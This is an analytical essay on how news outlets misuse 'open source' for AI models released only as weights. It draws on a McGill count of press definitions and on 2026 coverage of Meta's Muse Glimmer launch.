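Two thirds of the definitions that named a specific part of the model mentioned source code. But developers such as Meta and DeepSeek had published the weights and kept the training code private. Readers could easily have concluded that an AI model is a program someone wrote line by line.

The definitions were also vague about what users are allowed to do with the AI. About half described it as free, but only four mentioned a permissive or open source licence. Forty mentioned that users could modify the AI, and ten that they could study or inspect it.

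Some newspapers plainly misused the term "open source". In May 2023 The New York Times reported that Meta was giving away its AI "as open-source software", which it explained as code that people can freely copy, change and reuse. The article was about the first LLaMA, which Meta gave only to researchers it approved. Meta had also filed requests to take down leaked copies. Le Monde called the same model open source in June. The newspapers can't have taken the term from Zuckerberg's announcement of LLaMA, because he didn't use it there.

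In 2025 USA Today wrote that "the DeepSeek app is completely open-source". The weights of DeepSeek's R1 model are public, but the phone app is proprietary. This mistake could affect what readers do, because anyone who uses the app sends their conversations to DeepSeek. Readers might also assume that outside programmers had checked the app's code.

In 2023, The Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's rivals were building open source models whose training data researchers could examine. That was true of a few developers, such as EleutherAI, but readers who had seen Llama described as open source would naturally have assumed it was true of Meta too.

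A few articles were more careful. In 2024, The New York Times covered accusations of "openwashing", meaning that AI companies use the term "open source" too loosely. Le Monde directed readers to the European Open Source AI Index in 2025.

### How far to trust the counts

One person did most of the coding. This matters little for checking whether an article contains a phrase, but deciding what counts as a definition takes more judgement, and another coder might not have found exactly 92. The study also didn't test what readers understood, so its warnings about misleading them are inferences from the articles' text.

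The choice of search phrases may have affected the result. Four of the eleven phrases contained "open source", and the only one about weights was "open weights". The search could have missed an article that always wrote "open-weight model", although search engines often match close variants. It may have slightly undercounted the newer term, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of 146 to four.

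The selection of newspapers is narrow. It includes only five articles from USA Today and none from news agencies, broadcasters or specialist technology sites. China Daily isn't independent of the Chinese state and is written for foreign readers, so it may be a poor guide to what people in China read.

The study's biggest limit as a guide to current usage is that it ends in March 2025. Newspapers have had much more exposure to the term "open-weight" since then. OpenAI released gpt-oss as an "open-weight" model in August 2025, and the G7 ministers approved their categories in May 2026.

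### Reports of Meta's August 2026 launch

Meta's launch of Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026 allows a more recent comparison, because many newsrooms reported on the model within two days. Meta itself had used both "open-weight" and "open source", so reporters could choose either.

In a report carried by ABC News, the Associated Press used "open-source" in the headline and never mentioned weights. The text was more accurate, because it applied "open source" to Glimmer's licence, Apache 2.0, which does qualify. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called Glimmer itself a "new open-source AI model". Its article seems to come from the same AP report, since both contain the misprint "would also would". If so, an accurate description of the licence became a doubtful description of the model as the story passed between newsrooms or versions.

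The first sentence of Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) uses both terms, saying that Zuckerberg wants lower barriers for "open-source AI models" and that Meta has released an "open-weight model". Reuters explained that open-weight models come with "publicly accessible core components", a phrase that doesn't specify the components.

Nolan (2026) explained weights better in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, describing them as the trained parameters that people can download and modify. But Nolan called Glimmer "open-source" and Llama "open-weight", as if they were different kinds of release. The main difference is that Glimmer has the more permissive licence, which readers can't tell from either term.

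American public broadcasters preferred the older term, "open-source". WBUR used it in the headline *Meta announces pivot to open-source AI technology* (2026). In PBS News Hour's *What Meta's open-source model means for the future of AI* (2026), the presenter William Brangham described Glimmer as "what's known as an open-source model", which anyone can download, modify and use as they like. That is a fair summary of what the Apache licence allows. But when Brangham asked what "open-source" means, Mike Isaac of The New York Times talked about sharing code. He later summarised supporters' view as "more eyeballs equals safer", an argument that fits ordinary software much better than weights.

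Technology sites varied the most. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) used the older term, "open-source", without qualification, while Dent (2026) put it in quotation marks in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*. Thurrott's headline, *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version*, used both terms. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) used "open-weight".

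The two terms are also mixed in Chinese. The finance website 金融界 used both in the headline of *Meta押注“开放权重”AI* (2026), a report it took from International Finance News. The headline translates roughly as "Meta bets on 'open weights' AI: open-sourcing its strongest model, taking aim at OpenAI and Anthropic". As in English, the Chinese term for "open source" can also be a verb meaning "publish". According to the report, Meta would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and the public could then download and use the model.

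The choice of term mattered more for Muse Spark 1.2 than for Glimmer, because Meta hadn't yet released Muse Spark. Nolan, Ars Technica and eWeek reported that Meta would open or release the model's weights, and Meta did so in October. But the licence restricted use by large companies, so a reader expecting an open source model would have been disappointed. "Release the weights" is a safer description of a promised model, because it is accurate whatever the licence turns out to be.

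### Marcus's criticism of The New York Times

Marcus published his criticism on launch day, after seeing that morning's New York Times. He complained that its writers and editors had called Glimmer "open-source" in scare quotes, and argued that the quotation marks didn't make the model any more open. He compared an open-weight release to a cake without its recipe, because people can add icing but can't change the ingredients. In his view, companies that release only weights get most of the good press that open source software has earned, while giving others far fewer of the benefits.

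He was probably objecting to the headline *Meta Unveils ‘Open Source’ Version of Its Most Powerful A.I. Model* (2026), reproduced by AInauten News, a site that collects other publishers' stories. The full stops in "A.I." match the Times's style and the date fits too, but this isn't conclusive.

The Oman Observer ran the Times article the next day under a different headline, *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026), which doesn't use "open source". The text calls Glimmer an "open weights" model that is "not fully open source". The Times may have changed its wording after the criticism. The article may also have been right from the start with only the headline wrong, or the Omani editors may have written their own headline. The reprint has no correction note, though a reprint might leave one out.

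Even this version is confusing. It first describes "open source" models as ones that people can download and modify without payment or approval, which is true of Glimmer. Three paragraphs later, it says that Glimmer isn't fully open source because that would require making all of the model's "underlying code" public. It doesn't mention training data, although most of Marcus's examples depend on it. For instance, he wanted a developer to be able to remove all the Reddit text and retrain the model, and a regulator to be able to check the data for bias. The article also still calls Chinese companies' models "open-source", although the best known of them come without their training data too.

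Marcus's main point is right, but he doesn't use "open source" strictly either. He calls Nvidia's Nemotron a true open source model. Nvidia publishes much of the training data, but Nemotron 3's licence doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. He is also a little generous in crediting Zuckerberg with using the right term for Glimmer, since the essay published that day used "open source" repeatedly. In another post, however, Marcus accuses Zuckerberg of a "bait and switch".

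The quotation marks are more defensible than Marcus suggests, because they show readers that "open source" is Meta's term and that the newspaper may not agree with it. But readers can't tell from them what the disagreement is about, and someone who reads only the headline will probably remember the term without the quotation marks.

The headline may also have led readers to think that Glimmer was a downloadable version of Meta's most powerful model. Nolan reported that it was a much smaller model, which Meta had trained on the output of Muse Spark. This difference matters more than the label, and anyone worried about misuse would want to know it first.

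### Whether usage has changed

Of the 14 launch reports mentioned here or just below, at least eight used "open-weight" or "open weights", counting a topic tag. In the McGill study the figure was four of 156. The two figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that usage has changed a great deal. The 14 reports are not a random sample, several come from specialist sites of a kind the study left out, and only one, from The New York Times, originated at a newspaper in the study. Meta had also used "open-weight", so reporters may have been repeating the company's description.

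In April 2025, Reuters reported Meta's statement that two Llama 4 models would be "open source software", in an article that Fidelity republished as *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*. Sixteen months later, Reuters used "open-weight" in a headline about Meta. The headline shows that "open-weight" has become acceptable at a major news agency, but two articles are too few to show how often Reuters uses it.

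There doesn't seem to be a later count like the one by Paris and colleagues, so the current evidence consists of examples. These suggest that "open-weight" has entered general news without replacing "open source". A fairly easy way to test this would be to repeat the McGill search on the same six newspapers from April 2025 onwards, with "open-weight" added to the search phrases.

Explainers have become easier to find. Three appeared within ten days in July 2026, after powerful new Chinese models had put the subject in the news. Baba Aissa (2026) told French readers in *L'imprécision mène à « l'open-washing »* that the terms "open-weight" and "open-source" are permanently confused and that the industry takes advantage of this. PBS republished the explainer by Young. Davison (2026), writing for a South African technology site, asked in *What is Open Weights?* whether open weights are equivalent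 to open source AI. In September the Open Source Initiative published *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), which called for educating policymakers, developers and users about the difference.

Explainers may not change everyday reporting much. Young's explainer appeared on the PBS website 16 days before PBS News Hour called Glimmer an open-source model. Young also wrongly says that the Open Source Initiative's definition includes the training data, when it accepts a detailed description of the data instead. Baba Aissa (2026) was more consistent in the launch report *Meta dévoile Muse Glimmer*. Its summary says that Glimmer has an open licence, and the page is tagged "open-weights".

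A rule in a newsroom's style guide would probably have more effect, because editors apply it to every story. No major news organisation appears to have published one on "open-weight" and "open-source", although many keep their guides private.

### The familiar term in headlines

Editors have good reasons to write "open source". Many readers have seen the phrase before, while "open-weight" means nothing to someone who doesn't know that a model has weights. Meta, many other developers and many of the people who run their models also say "open source". A headline has no room for a definition, so readers may learn more from the familiar term even though it is less accurate.

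But "open source" describes some models more loosely than others. The table compares three models with what a reader might reasonably expect the term to mean.

| Expectation | Muse Glimmer | Llama 4 | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can download it free | Yes | Yes, after accepting Meta's terms | Yes |
| Anyone may use it for any purpose | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outsiders can examine the training data | No | No | Yes |

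Calling Glimmer "open source" does little harm to readers who only want to run a model at home. It is more misleading in an article about safety or regulation, where readers may think the term means that independent experts can check how Meta made the model. They might then support lighter rules for "open source" AI because they expect scrutiny that isn't possible.

Paris and colleagues advise journalists to write "open weights" for models such as Llama 3 and R1, even if the developer calls them open source, and never to call a model "open source software". They reserve "open source AI" for models like Olmo, but also allow it for BLOOM, whose licence forbids some uses. The Open Source Initiative would disagree about BLOOM. For a general newspaper, this disagreement matters less than describing Llama and R1 correctly, since those models appear in the news far more often.

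Headline writers can often avoid both terms. "Meta releases free AI model that runs on a laptop" is short, accurate and clear to someone who has never heard of weights. PBS News Hour came close when it introduced Glimmer as a "new free artificial intelligence tool", but it called the model open-source a moment later. The article can explain in a sentence that Meta has published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but not the training data. If the licence limits who may use the model, as Llama 4's does, the article needs another sentence to say so.
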